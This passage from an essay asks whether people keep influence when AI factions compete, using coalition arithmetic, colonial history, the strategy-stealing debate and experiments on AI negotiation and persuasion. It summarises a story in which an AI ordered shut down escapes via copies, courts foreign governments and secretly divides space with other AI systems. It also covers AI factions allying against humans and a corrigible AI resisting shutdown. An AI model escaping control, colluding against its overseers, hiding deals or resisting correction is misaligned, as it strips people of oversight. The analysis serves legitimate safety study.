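| Factions 40, 30 and 26, people 4 | Any two factions | 0 |
| One merged faction 96, people 4 | The merged faction alone | 0 |
| Four factions with 24 each, people 4 | Any three parties | 1/5 |
| Twenty-four factions with 4 each, people 4 | Any thirteen parties | 1/25 |

In the second row, people still have 4 percent but are never pivotal. To be pivotal, they would have to join a coalition that held more than 46 percent and no more than 50. No single faction has that much, and any two have at least 56. If the two factions in the first row merge, people's value also drops from a third to zero. Having many rivals therefore does not guarantee people influence. They get a value equal to their share when there are two dozen small factions, but may get none when there are three large ones.

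The first row also holds only if the race is very close. Suppose both factions double their power every year and one started a month earlier. It has 49.4 percent of the power, its rival has 46.6 percent, and each needs the people's 4 percent to reach a majority. With a two-month lead, the first faction has 50.8 percent and no longer needs the people. People can help either side win only if the lead is under about six weeks, or about ten days if their own share fell to 1 percent.

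A value of one third is an average, and the actual result could be harsher. If each pair of parties is equally likely to form an alliance and the winners split the prize evenly, people have a two in three chance of getting half of it and a one in three chance of getting nothing. That would be tolerable if the losers could try again next year. If losing once meant losing for good, people would have about a 13 percent chance of getting through five such contests.

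### What the game takes for granted

The game assumes that the 4 percent counts towards winning, but that depends on how the factions settle their disputes. In a contest over planning permission, the board's vote counts in full as long as the loser accepts the result. If the factions fight with hacking systems and drones, voters and shareholders might add nothing to either side, or get in the way.

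People would also have to act together. If half of the 4 percent joined each faction, both factions would have 50 percent, and the people would cancel one another out. Countries, companies and political parties would each seek their own deal, and some would accept a poor one to avoid getting none.

People who help an AI faction in return for a promise need the faction to keep it after winning, when it no longer needs them. This is a commitment problem in which people are the weaker party. They could ask for their reward in advance, but the faction would then have to worry that they would switch sides.

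The factions would also have to prefer a human ally to a deal with each other. Suppose they are fighting over a prize worth 100. If they settle, each gets 50 without a fight. If one of them joins with the people and wins, and the fight destroys 20, then 80 is left. The faction would give the people at most 30 of that, because it could have had 50 by settling. If the fight would destroy 50 or more, the faction has nothing to offer them. The people's bargaining position is therefore best when war between the factions destroys little, but they might be living where the war takes place.

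*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that the factions would nearly always settle with each other. In its example, a tribe's territory attracts two industrial nations that hate each other. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. But the nations meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and that nation hints at the offer to gain an advantage in unrelated talks. The second nation learns of the plan and makes a better offer than the tribe could. The two nations then make a deal at the tribe's expense, without having to like or trust each other.

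The essay attributes this to how much and how quickly the parties can communicate. Each round of talks lets those present protect their interests, and the weak attend few rounds. This is a plausible reason to expect people to do badly, even if AI systems can't read one another's minds. In a reply, one reader expects AI systems that are partly aligned with people to form a coalition around that shared concern, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. Such a coalition would help people a great deal, mainly because its members partly wanted what people want and only secondarily because they had rivals.

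### A bidding war for human allies

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a long piece of fiction by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a bidding war of this kind from start to finish. In the story, three American companies are within about a month of one another in AI development. The American president orders the shutdown of the most capable system, Agent-4, because it is probably misaligned. But Agent-4 has already arranged for copies of itself to escape. It contacts the leaders of several dozen countries, tells them that the United States plans to dominate the world, and offers them the technology to keep up.

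The United States responds with its own offer. Governments that let inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4 will share 15 percent of America's AI computing power, and America's closest allies will get limited votes on the most important decisions about AI. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen others, including Brazil and India, refuse and begin using Agent-4. Within a few weeks, governments with no advanced AI of their own have received offers that nobody would have made without the rivalry.

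But the AI systems then contact one another. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, control enough weapons to make a war terrible, though they would probably lose it. They settle with Elara-3, the aligned American system. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole arrangement, while the other two tell their host governments only about a public arms treaty.

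Agent-4's hosts had sold it their support, but it later got a better offer. Some of them had also put it in charge of drones and missiles, which gave it much of its bargaining power. The story can't show how likely any of this is, and one member of the group comments that its events seem a bit too fast and optimistic. It does show how short the profitable period could be, since the bidding begins in November and the systems settle in December.

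### Siam between Britain and France

Siam, now Thailand, is a slower-moving historical example of a weak power among strong ones. It was the only country in Southeast Asia that Europeans never colonised. By the 1890s it lay between British territory in Burma and Malaya and French territory in Indochina.

The Siamese government hoped that Britain would support it against France. In July 1893, French gunboats forced their way past a fort at the mouth of Bangkok's river. Britain advised Siam to give in, and Siam surrendered the land east of the Mekong, which makes up most of modern Laos. The agreement that did most to protect Siam came three years later, when Britain and France promised each other, without Siam as a party, that they would keep their troops out of its central river valley.

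King Chulalongkorn toured Europe in 1897 to win friends, and his government built railways and modernised its administration and laws. It also kept giving up territory, ceding the provinces around Angkor to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return, both countries gave up some of their subjects' exemptions from Siamese courts. Siam joined the First World War on the Allied side in 1917 and sent a small force to France. During the 1920s, most Western powers revised the unequal treaties they had imposed on it.

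Siam kept its king, capital and heartland, but it lost much of its outer territory, and for decades it couldn't set its own tariffs or try many of the foreigners on its soil. Britain and France settled most of their colonial quarrels in 1904, but by then both found an independent Siam convenient. It served as a buffer between them until December 1941, when Japan, which had become the strongest power in the region, invaded.

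Siam failed to turn Britain and France against each other in 1893, when it most needed to, and survived largely because each empire preferred a weak neighbour to a strong one. People might benefit in the same way. Two AI firms might both agree to leave the river site with the city, because each would rather the board owned it than its rival did. The board wouldn't need to be pivotal, or even to take part in the talks.

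### The Iroquois and the fall of New France

The Iroquois, or Haudenosaunee, are a confederacy of five and later six nations from what is now New York State. In the seventeenth century they fought long, damaging wars with the French and their Indigenous allies. In the summer of 1701 they made peace with New France at Montreal and renewed their friendship with the English at Albany at almost the same time.

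For most of the next half-century, the confederacy kept out of the wars between the two empires as far as it could. It traded with both and received gifts from them, because each feared that Iroquois warriors would join the other. The Iroquois governed themselves and kept their homeland, though individual nations sometimes took sides and settlers kept pressing on their borders. Iroquois diplomats had dealt with Europeans for generations and understood their quarrels well, which put them in a much better position than the tribe in the story.

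British troops took Montreal in 1760, and France formally gave up Canada in 1763. With no French rival to outbid, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the gifts. The Iroquois had the same warriors and villages as before, but they had lost much of their bargaining power because, in terms of the majority game, one of the two large parties had left.

During the American Revolution, the Iroquois again had two rivals to choose between, and this time they split. Most of the nations fought for Britain, while many Oneida and Tuscarora helped the Americans. American troops burned dozens of Iroquois towns in 1779. In the peace treaty of 1783, Britain handed the territory to the United States without mentioning its Indigenous allies. The nations that had fought for Britain lost most of their land. The Oneida also lost most of theirs to New York within a few decades, even though they had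 helped the Americans.

### Indian princes under British protection

In the 1790s a prince in southern or central India could still choose between several powers, including the British East India Company, Mysore and the Maratha states. French officers also trained and commanded troops for Indian rulers, including a large force for the Nizam of Hyderabad.

In 1798, he signed a treaty with the Company under which he dismissed the French officers and paid for British-led troops in his territory. Two years later he agreed not to negotiate with other powers without the Company's consent. The British called this a subsidiary alliance, and many other princes accepted similar terms. Each treaty left the other princes with one fewer possible ally. The Company defeated Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas by 1818, and after that a prince who disliked his treaty had nobody to turn to.

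The princes kept their thrones, their palaces and much of their authority over taxes and courts, but gave up control of foreign policy and, in practice, of their defence. In 1801 the ruler of Awadh gave the Company about half his territory in place of payments for the troops that protected him. In 1856 the Company annexed the rest on the grounds that a later ruler governed badly. The British became more careful about annexing states only after the rebellion of 1857, when many princes had stayed loyal and proved useful. The princes' states lasted until the British left in 1947. Almost all of them joined India or Pakistan within months, and Indian troops occupied Hyderabad in 1948. India abolished the princes' remaining allowances and privileges in 1971.

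These rulers had conditional agency for well over a century. Many lived in luxury, and some governed well, building schools and railways that the British hadn't asked for.

### What the weaker side had to sell

All these peoples had something that the stronger powers needed. The Iroquois had warriors who knew the country, the princes had taxes and soldiers, and Siam had rice, teak and a position between two empires. AI systems that outperformed people at everything would have much less use for human soldiers or workers. People might still hold legal authority and own land, chips and power stations. A faction could use any of these, but it might also be able to take them.

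The historical balances also changed slowly enough for people to adjust. The Iroquois had about sixty years between the Peace of Montreal and the fall of New France. AI factions might overtake one another in months, before a parliament could decide which to support. AI systems might also be able to merge, which Britain and France could not do. Chulalongkorn could speak English with British ministers and judge for himself whether they were bluffing, but people might have no comparable way to judge a superior AI system.

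The comparison with the Iroquois is too pessimistic in one respect. Unlike the Iroquois, who didn't build the British Empire or write its laws, people design AI systems, own the companies that run them, and start with nearly all the world's property. If people realized in time that they were bargaining, they would have a strong position at first.

### When people could play one faction against another

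People have the best chance of gaining from rivalry between AI factions when no faction can win alone but one could win with their support. They need to hold something that helps a faction win but would lose much of its value if seized. A planning board's consent is an example where courts are working, because a permit obtained by force is worth little. The factions must also find it hard to reach a settlement, or expect each other to break one.

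Some countries are already trying to gain from rivalry between human governments. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) is about "swing states" in the competition between the United States and China over AI. These states can offer electricity, customers or sites for data centres, which both sides still need, and their officials can understand both governments. If they do well, that would be good evidence about bargaining between roughly comparable minds, but only weak evidence about bargaining with superior ones.

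How people use a good position also matters. Siam used some of its years as a buffer state to develop railways, an administration and law codes that made it harder to treat as a colony. A city could ask for payment in things that would still be useful after the contest, such as its own power station and staff trained to run it. It could also ask for payment in stages, so that neither side had to trust the other with much at once.

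The princes' experience suggests being especially careful about exclusive deals. A prince who gave up his other partners got good protection at first, but had no one else to turn to when the terms got worse. Likewise, one group of firms might offer the electricity board a lower price if the city signs with it alone for thirty years. The board would probably do better to keep buying a fifth of its power from the other group, even at a higher price. Otherwise the second group will leave the city, and the first will no longer have to compete for the board's approval.

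## The view that people can compete through AI systems of their own

A city that buys power from two groups of firms still has to bargain with both. The electricity board would bargain better if it had its own AI system that was about as capable as the firms' systems and tried to get what the board wants. The last of the five views applies this idea to humanity as a whole. People own nearly everything at the start, and if aligned AI managed it for them, they might keep their position without being good at anything themselves.

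In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) compares people who compete through their own AI systems to parents who hire a security guard. The guard does the work, but the parents' care for their children determines what the work is for. Carlsmith expects AI to eventually outdo people at almost every kind of work. He doesn't think it follows that human values would lose, because the AI systems that do the work best might still serve those values.

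### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) is the usual statement of this view. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much *flexible influence*. Flexible influence is power or resources that the holder can later use for any purpose they choose.

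The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of board games. Christiano imagines the people's AI finding a plan through the same kind of search its rival used, rather than watching the rival and copying each move. The argument depends on aligned AI because people can't carry out such a search themselves.

The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips already has a use for a steel mill. Copying its whole plan would leave people with paperclips, so they should copy only how it acquires the mill and then decide what to make. This is easy with money, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account.

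Strategies can be harder to copy in politics. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre helps one set of values but has no equivalent for another. A group with those other values might then have to set up a different parliament, and he isn't sure that even this would let it copy the strategy.

### Why people might expect to keep 99 percent

If people control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1 percent, Christiano expects people to keep about 99 percent of the influence. His reason comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares.

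Suppose an unaligned AI runs one of 100 investment funds of equal size, and people with aligned AI run the other 99. Each human fund adopts whatever method the unaligned AI chooses and makes its own random choices where the method calls for them. The funds then differ only in name, so each can expect 1 percent of the final total, and the human funds together can expect 99 percent. This is true even if nobody knows in advance which resources will matter.

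The 99 funds don't have to act together. This is a big advantage over the bargaining between two AI factions, where humans who split between the sides cancel out each other's influence. Taylor thinks a small group could probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, but these funds share no secret to discover.

Her general result is that a coalition with at least k/(k + 1) of the players, where k is a whole number, can expect at least k/(k + 1) of the total. For 99 players out of 100, k is 99. A smaller majority may be guaranteed less than its share of the players. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and those who pick the less popular colour split the total. A team of two picks one of each. If the other three all pick blue, the team's red player gets everything. If they pick two blues and a red, the two red players, one from each team, get half each. So the team of three,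 with 60 percent of the players, can't get more than 50 percent of the total.

A group below half has no useful guarantee. Suppose everyone names a number from one to a million, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random number, which leaves each outsider a one in a million chance of getting anything. These games are artificial, but they show how much a group could lose by falling from 51 percent to 49.

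People's total expected share also doesn't show how ownership is divided among them. If one of the 100 funds eventually takes everything, that share is still 99 percent because there is a 99 percent chance that some human fund wins, though the city's own fund has only a 1 percent chance. The symmetry argument is about people in total, so it holds even if one family ends up owning the world and controlling every parliament.

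Real competitors are in different circumstances. A firm beside a river and a firm in a desert can't expect the same result from the same plan. Taylor says people would instead need to copy how a rival turns its circumstances into a plan, and she doesn't find it obvious how they could.

### Where copying could fail

Christiano treats his assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The 23 readers who estimated the chance that it is close enough to the truth to act on were mostly more doubtful, with a median answer of 28 percent. This was only a straw poll of self-selected readers, but several of the eleven possible failures do look serious for institutions.

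Christiano considers unsolved alignment the most important obstacle. If developers can build very capable AI but can't control its goals, building it is an excellent strategy for anyone who happens to share those goals, and nobody else can copy that strategy. People might legally own 99 percent of the machines while the machines pursued other goals. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99 percent of resources and didn't fight one another would probably keep their dominant position, but he wondered how they would reach it. He usually worried about futures in which people deployed AI without having solved alignment, and he expected the unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources.

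Human bodies are another weakness. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people live on. Taylor's result doesn't cover such threats. As Lukas Finnveden notes in a comment on Christiano's essay, it assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain, whereas a plague simply destroys things. Christiano adds that machines depend on complicated infrastructure and might be more fragile than people. As a last resort, people could go into storage and come back later, but they couldn't run their institutions in the meantime. Christiano thinks storage almost certainly won't be necessary.

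If an AI does whatever its user wants, a rival can redirect it by changing what the user wants, and might not need to hurt anyone. To redirect the electricity board's AI, a rival would have to persuade four of the board's seven members.

Christiano also returns to his worry that organisations pursuing measurable goals could have a lasting advantage, whether people or AI systems run them. He worried less about this than about AI alignment, because he considered institutions weaker than the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees may be cleverer than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. This is less reassuring for a company run by AI systems, which might not need employees and would have to pay shareholders only if they could tell what it was doing.

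The hardest rival to copy would be one whose only goal is growth. Carlsmith calls such goals "locust-like", though he comes to regret the name. He imagines a system that burns up a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. On a smaller scale, a data-centre firm might drain a city's river to expand slightly faster. The city can't copy that plan without losing the river it wanted to keep. It could propose that both sides stop if the rival had some use for the river, but it can't do so with this firm, which seeks only to grow.

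Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help rivals avoid races that leave all of them worse off. But he sees little alternative to keeping a system that values growth for its own sake small, or preventing anyone from building it. He also finds the powers this would require frightening. If he is right, people can't rely on their own AI systems alone and will also need a government strong enough to limit which competitors can exist.

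### What slower growth would cost

Many of these weaknesses would make human-held assets grow more slowly than the unaligned AI's, and the damage depends on how long that lasts. Let g_h be the factor by which human-held assets grow each year and g_u the factor for the unaligned AI's assets. If people start with 99 percent and neither side robs the other, the ratio of human to unaligned assets after t years is 99 × (g_h / g_u)^t. The human share falls to half when that ratio reaches one, which takes

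t = ln(99) / ln(g_u / g_h) years.

If human assets grow by 20 percent a year and the AI's by 30 percent, this takes about 57 years. If human assets grow by 28 percent, it takes about 296 years. The table shows the human share over time.

| Years | Human assets grow 20%, AI's 30% | Human assets grow 28%, AI's 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| 30 | 90% | 98.4% |
| 60 | 45% | 97.5% |
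| 90 | 7% | 96.1% |

The growth rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. In the middle column, people would see little change for a decade and then lose most of their share within a lifetime. When they lost their majority, they would still be about 35,000 times richer than at the start.

The 296-year figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because assets growing by 28 percent a year for that long would increase more than 10^31-fold, and growth would surely slow long before then. People with a small handicap might therefore never lose their majority.

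A one-time loss does surprisingly little harm to people who start far ahead. If they lost half of everything they owned while learning to align their AI systems, their share of wealth would fall from 99 percent to 98. The careful firm in the competition argument was in a harder position because it started level with its rival. People can take care without losing much of their share, provided they do so while they are still far ahead.

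Spending works similarly. People want to live on their wealth as well as reinvest it, while an unaligned AI might reinvest everything. Christiano argues that people who care less about the distant future give such an AI a one-time advantage. In the arithmetic, this would be like people setting aside nine tenths of their wealth at the start to enjoy and investing the rest as well as the AI does. They would then have about 91 percent of the invested assets. But if they spent 5 percent of everything each year, and their investments otherwise grew as fast as the AI's, their share would fall to half in about 90 years. At 1 percent a year, it would take about 457 years.

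People can also make bad decisions. Christiano worries that some will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". That would do more harm than spending the money, since it would add to the AI's own resources.

### Whether an AI should go along with its user's mistakes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, thought that a *corrigible* AI, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, might be at a permanent disadvantage because it defers to them. In the comments on Christiano's essay, he argued that users make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't. An AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that works out what its user really wants and plans for it with superhuman skill, and unaligned AI systems would exploit every error.

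Christiano replied that he had in mind broader instructions than telling an AI to start a car company because the user had heard that those were profitable. The user would tell it to make her money and keep her in control of the company and its profits, or simply to gain influence she could use later. The AI could use all its skill to carry out such an instruction.

Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing, in which an AI might learn that its user wanted an appointment on Tuesday and didn't want to inconvenience anyone. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that an AI was safe and much more broadly when arguing that it could compete.

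Christiano answered that the narrow examples described steps in training, and that the finished AI would learn from an even more capable one. He also said that he meant *preferences on reflection*, roughly what the user would want after thinking it through. A user may not be able to tell whether she is in control of a situation. So when she asks to stay in control, her AI has to aim for what she would count as control if she understood everything, rather than just make her feel in charge.

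This seems a good answer to the complaint about competitiveness. If a user would, on reflection, want her AI to gather whatever resources its rivals are gathering, the AI can do so even if she never thinks of them. But, as Dai noticed, the AI might also resist being switched off if it concluded that, on reflection, she would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that preferences on reflection might sometimes favour an AI that couldn't be corrected, but he thought it might be wise to make AI systems accept correction anyway, in case they had misjudged what people wanted.

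That precaution would bring back some of the handicap, depending on how often people intervened and how wrong they were. If they rarely intervened, the handicap might resemble the one in the right-hand column of the table. Dai's example of chess suggests that it could be much worse. A person playing against a superhuman program may know that the program is gaining the better position and still not know how to respond. She can compete only by letting a program of her own choose every move. If real contests are like this, any decision that people insist on making themselves could lose the contest.

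Preferences on reflection are even harder to apply to public bodies. Suppose the electricity board votes four to three against a new power station, and its AI predicts that after a year of study the vote would have been five to two in favour. The city may be better off if the AI builds the station. But the vote the members actually cast is the one with legal force, and residents who disliked the result could no longer change it by replacing one of the four. A private investor might welcome an AI that acted on what she would want after reflection, but an elected board that allowed this would be giving away power that voters had entrusted to it.

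### Who is choosing when the AI has the plan

Suppose the board's AI is loyal and capable. It negotiates forty connected contracts that keep the homes' supply at 600 megawatts through the next ten winters. The board approves the plan in an afternoon, though no member could have devised it or can follow all of it.

When the board approves an AI's plan, it may be choosing the goal, picking from a few options or ratifying what is already settled. Which one it is depends on what would have happened if the board had said no. If the AI would have looked for another way to meet the board's goal, such as keeping homes warm, the board controls what matters to it. If the AI had prepared three plans and would have considered no others, the board has much less control. If the AI had to sign the contracts before the meeting because a rival was about to, the board's approval changes nothing, even though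 the AI is acting in the board's interest.

Flexible influence makes this harder to judge because people can gain it before choosing a goal. Christiano suggests that an AI could get into a good position and then ask the user what to do with it. Carlsmith describes a similar world, in which everyone's AI assistant makes money and fights wars, then brings back resources for its owner to spend. He calls this idea weird and alien, though he thinks it has some merit. In such a world, people would exercise their agency mostly by spending what their AI systems had gained.

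A city board that competes through its own AI might never spend its gains. Every year the AI could advise, correctly, that the city would fall behind if it spent them now. After thirty years of following this advice, the city would have an enormous fund and the same library, and the board would have kept its share of influence without using it. The board would show more agency if it overruled the AI one year and built a new library, even though the city would lose a little of its lead.

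How an institution gets results also matters. Carlsmith observes that an AI willing to lie, cheat and steal has strategies that a decent rival won't copy. Refusing to use them may cost a company some profit, but a court may have nothing to gain from using them, because a court that wins influence by skipping hearings has stopped doing its job. Strategy-stealing therefore suits an investment fund or an army better than a court or a parliament, whose members have to argue in public and accept losing votes.

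People might have trouble noticing if their approval became a formality. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people could lose their agency without any one moment that clearly marked the loss. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that governments and organisations track how many humans are in the groups whose agreement settles a decision. They also recommend checking whether people could take decision-making back from AI, which requires keeping staff who know how to make the decisions.

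For the electricity board, that might mean employing a dozen negotiators who rarely negotiate. The expense looks manageable, since even at 1 percent of human assets a year, people would keep their majority for more than four centuries. Requiring the negotiators to understand every plan before it went ahead would be a greater burden, because they might need a week and a rival's AI could withdraw its offer in seconds.

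## What happens when AI systems of unequal strength act for people

Not everyone will be able to get an AI system as good as their rivals', although the strategy-stealing assumption requires it. A city may not be able to afford one, or the company that makes it may refuse to sell. Researchers have begun to measure how much worse people do when a weaker AI acts for them, but so far they have studied deals over used bicycles and imaginary houses rather than power contracts.

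### A market in Anthropic's office

In December 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long classified market for 69 of its San Francisco employees, each with $100 to spend, and let its Claude models do all the trading. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) explains that Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone, and one bought a man the same snowboard he already owned.

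Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same volunteers in each. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The volunteers didn't know about this difference until the end. They exchanged real goods based on only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

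Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the mixed markets give a fairly direct measure of how much people lost by having the weaker one. The p-value in the table is the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | People with Opus, compared with people with Haiku | p-value |
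|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

A couple of dollars is noticeable when the median item costs $12. Someone who made five deals through Haiku would have been about $13 worse off than with Opus. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be somewhat too large, because Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

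Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more for their goods, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who gave them didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that this somewhat conflicts with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's instructions do affect how well their agents perform.

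### Whether the losers noticed

After the trading, the volunteers saw their results from all four markets without knowing which model had acted for them in each. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 volunteers who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku.

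Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on prices. With only 28 people, a split had to be at least 20 to 8 to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. An average fairness score near 4 can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. And the volunteers had a good reason not to mind much, since someone who gets the books she wanted may be happy even if she overpaid by $3.

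The experiment also covered only volunteers from one company, who bought and sold cheap second-hand goods among colleagues through models from one developer. The losses with Haiku were all simulated, because no goods changed hands in the mixed markets. Anthropic didn't try to make the market competitive, so the results are weak evidence about firms with millions of dollars at stake.

A city could discover a bad deal more easily than these volunteers could. In Project Deal, the weaker model cost people about 13 percent of the average price. If the electricity board lost the same proportion on supply contracts worth $50 million a year, though there is no evidence that it would, it would overpay by $6.5 million. That is more than enough to pay an auditor to compare the contracts with those of neighbouring cities. But the auditor would find the problem only if some of those cities had better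 negotiators. If they all used the same weak model against the same firms, an overpriced contract would look normal.

### Whether the stronger model always wins

Anthropic notes that its results resemble those of an earlier experiment with simulated consumer sales. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models from Alibaba's Qwen family got bigger discounts when buying and higher profits when selling. The choice of model mattered considerably more for the seller than for the buyer. If this were also true of electricity sales, a city that mostly buys power would gain less from a better model than the firms that sell to it.

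Other experiments don't find such a clear advantage. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining in supply chains and found that the most capable of three OpenAI models tended to strike "fairer" deals that gave more of the gains to the seller. A company that used its best model for purchasing might therefore not get the best price. That might be fine in an office market, but a public body has a duty to its residents and may not want an agent that gives sellers a better deal at their expense.

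In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models haggled over the price of a house. GPT-4.1-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, frequently captured all the available gain when it was selling, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when the scenario favoured it. In one scenario, the buyer has young children, lives in an apartment and has no other house in view. Yet without background information about the house, some models settled on about $225,000 whichever side had the stronger position. Such an agent would be a serious problem for the electricity board when two groups of firms wanted its river site, because it might accept the price it would have taken from a single bidder.

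These tests used different tasks and mostly older models, so they don't refute Project Deal. They suggest that the choice of model can change a price meaningfully, but a larger or newer model isn't always the better negotiator. The board would have to try several models on its own kind of contract, perhaps by replaying last year's negotiations. None of the experiments involved AI systems that were far better than people at bargaining, so the results don't show how large the gap might become.

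*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two of several proposals for protecting people with weak agents, a baseline service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It says an easy solution is unlikely. Neither proposal has had a real trial. Matching agents by ability might work in a market like Anthropic's, where one Haiku user could trade with another. The electricity board couldn't use matching, because the board has to deal with whoever runs the grid. A baseline service would be more useful to the board, provided the baseline rose as the firms' models improved.

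The paper also observes that agents could help people against online platforms, which already have a lot of power over their users. People with weak agents might therefore be better off than people with none, even if they lost ground to those with strong ones.

### Whether people can judge what AI systems tell them

Board members could also read the contract themselves, listen to the arguments and vote. This is the traditional check on a bad negotiator, but it works only if a skilful advocate can't easily talk the board into a bad deal.

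Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI systems are in nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

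The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Their lead was 8.2 points over ordinary people and 5.9 over professional canvassers. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind when they tried again.

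In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, compared with donations from people who had chatted about something else. Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21 pence.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but the accuracy of those claims made little difference. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling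 that the persuader had lied or made things up (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to almost nothing.

These findings are about individuals. The participants were paid volunteers who talked privately with a stranger about matters they had no power to decide. Board members would hear from opponents, get advice from their staff and answer to voters if things went badly. But an operator's AI could talk privately with each board member too.

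The experiments suggest some rules an institution could adopt. The board could limit the length of submissions, as many courts do, so that nobody could win by volume. The board would still face a very good advocate, since the slowed-down AI did as well as the coached debaters. The board could also vote twice on long contracts, several months apart, because most of the persuasive effect should have worn off by the second vote. That would help less if the operator's AI kept talking to the members in the meantime, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

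Another option is for the board to have its own AI check the operator's claims. This would catch many false ones, at least if the checker was accurate and didn't share some models' bias towards machine-written text. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even when both sides have equally good AI, the companies that supply the models could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The board and the operator might then both depend on those companies.

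### Whether satisfaction is evidence of good service

After Project Deal, nearly half of the people surveyed said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used. Public bodies often judge services similarly, by asking their users. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, including Duvenaud, gives a reason to be careful about relying on users' answers.

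The researchers had AI models examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for the potential to give users false beliefs, to replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or to lead them to act against their own values. Severe potential was most common for false beliefs, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

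A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any, just as most doctors could badly mislead their patients but don't. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations. In another 0.018 percent, users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report bad advice.

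In a separate sample of more than half a million user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential were rated higher than average. Users who had visibly acted against their values gave lower ratings, but users who had come to believe something false gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

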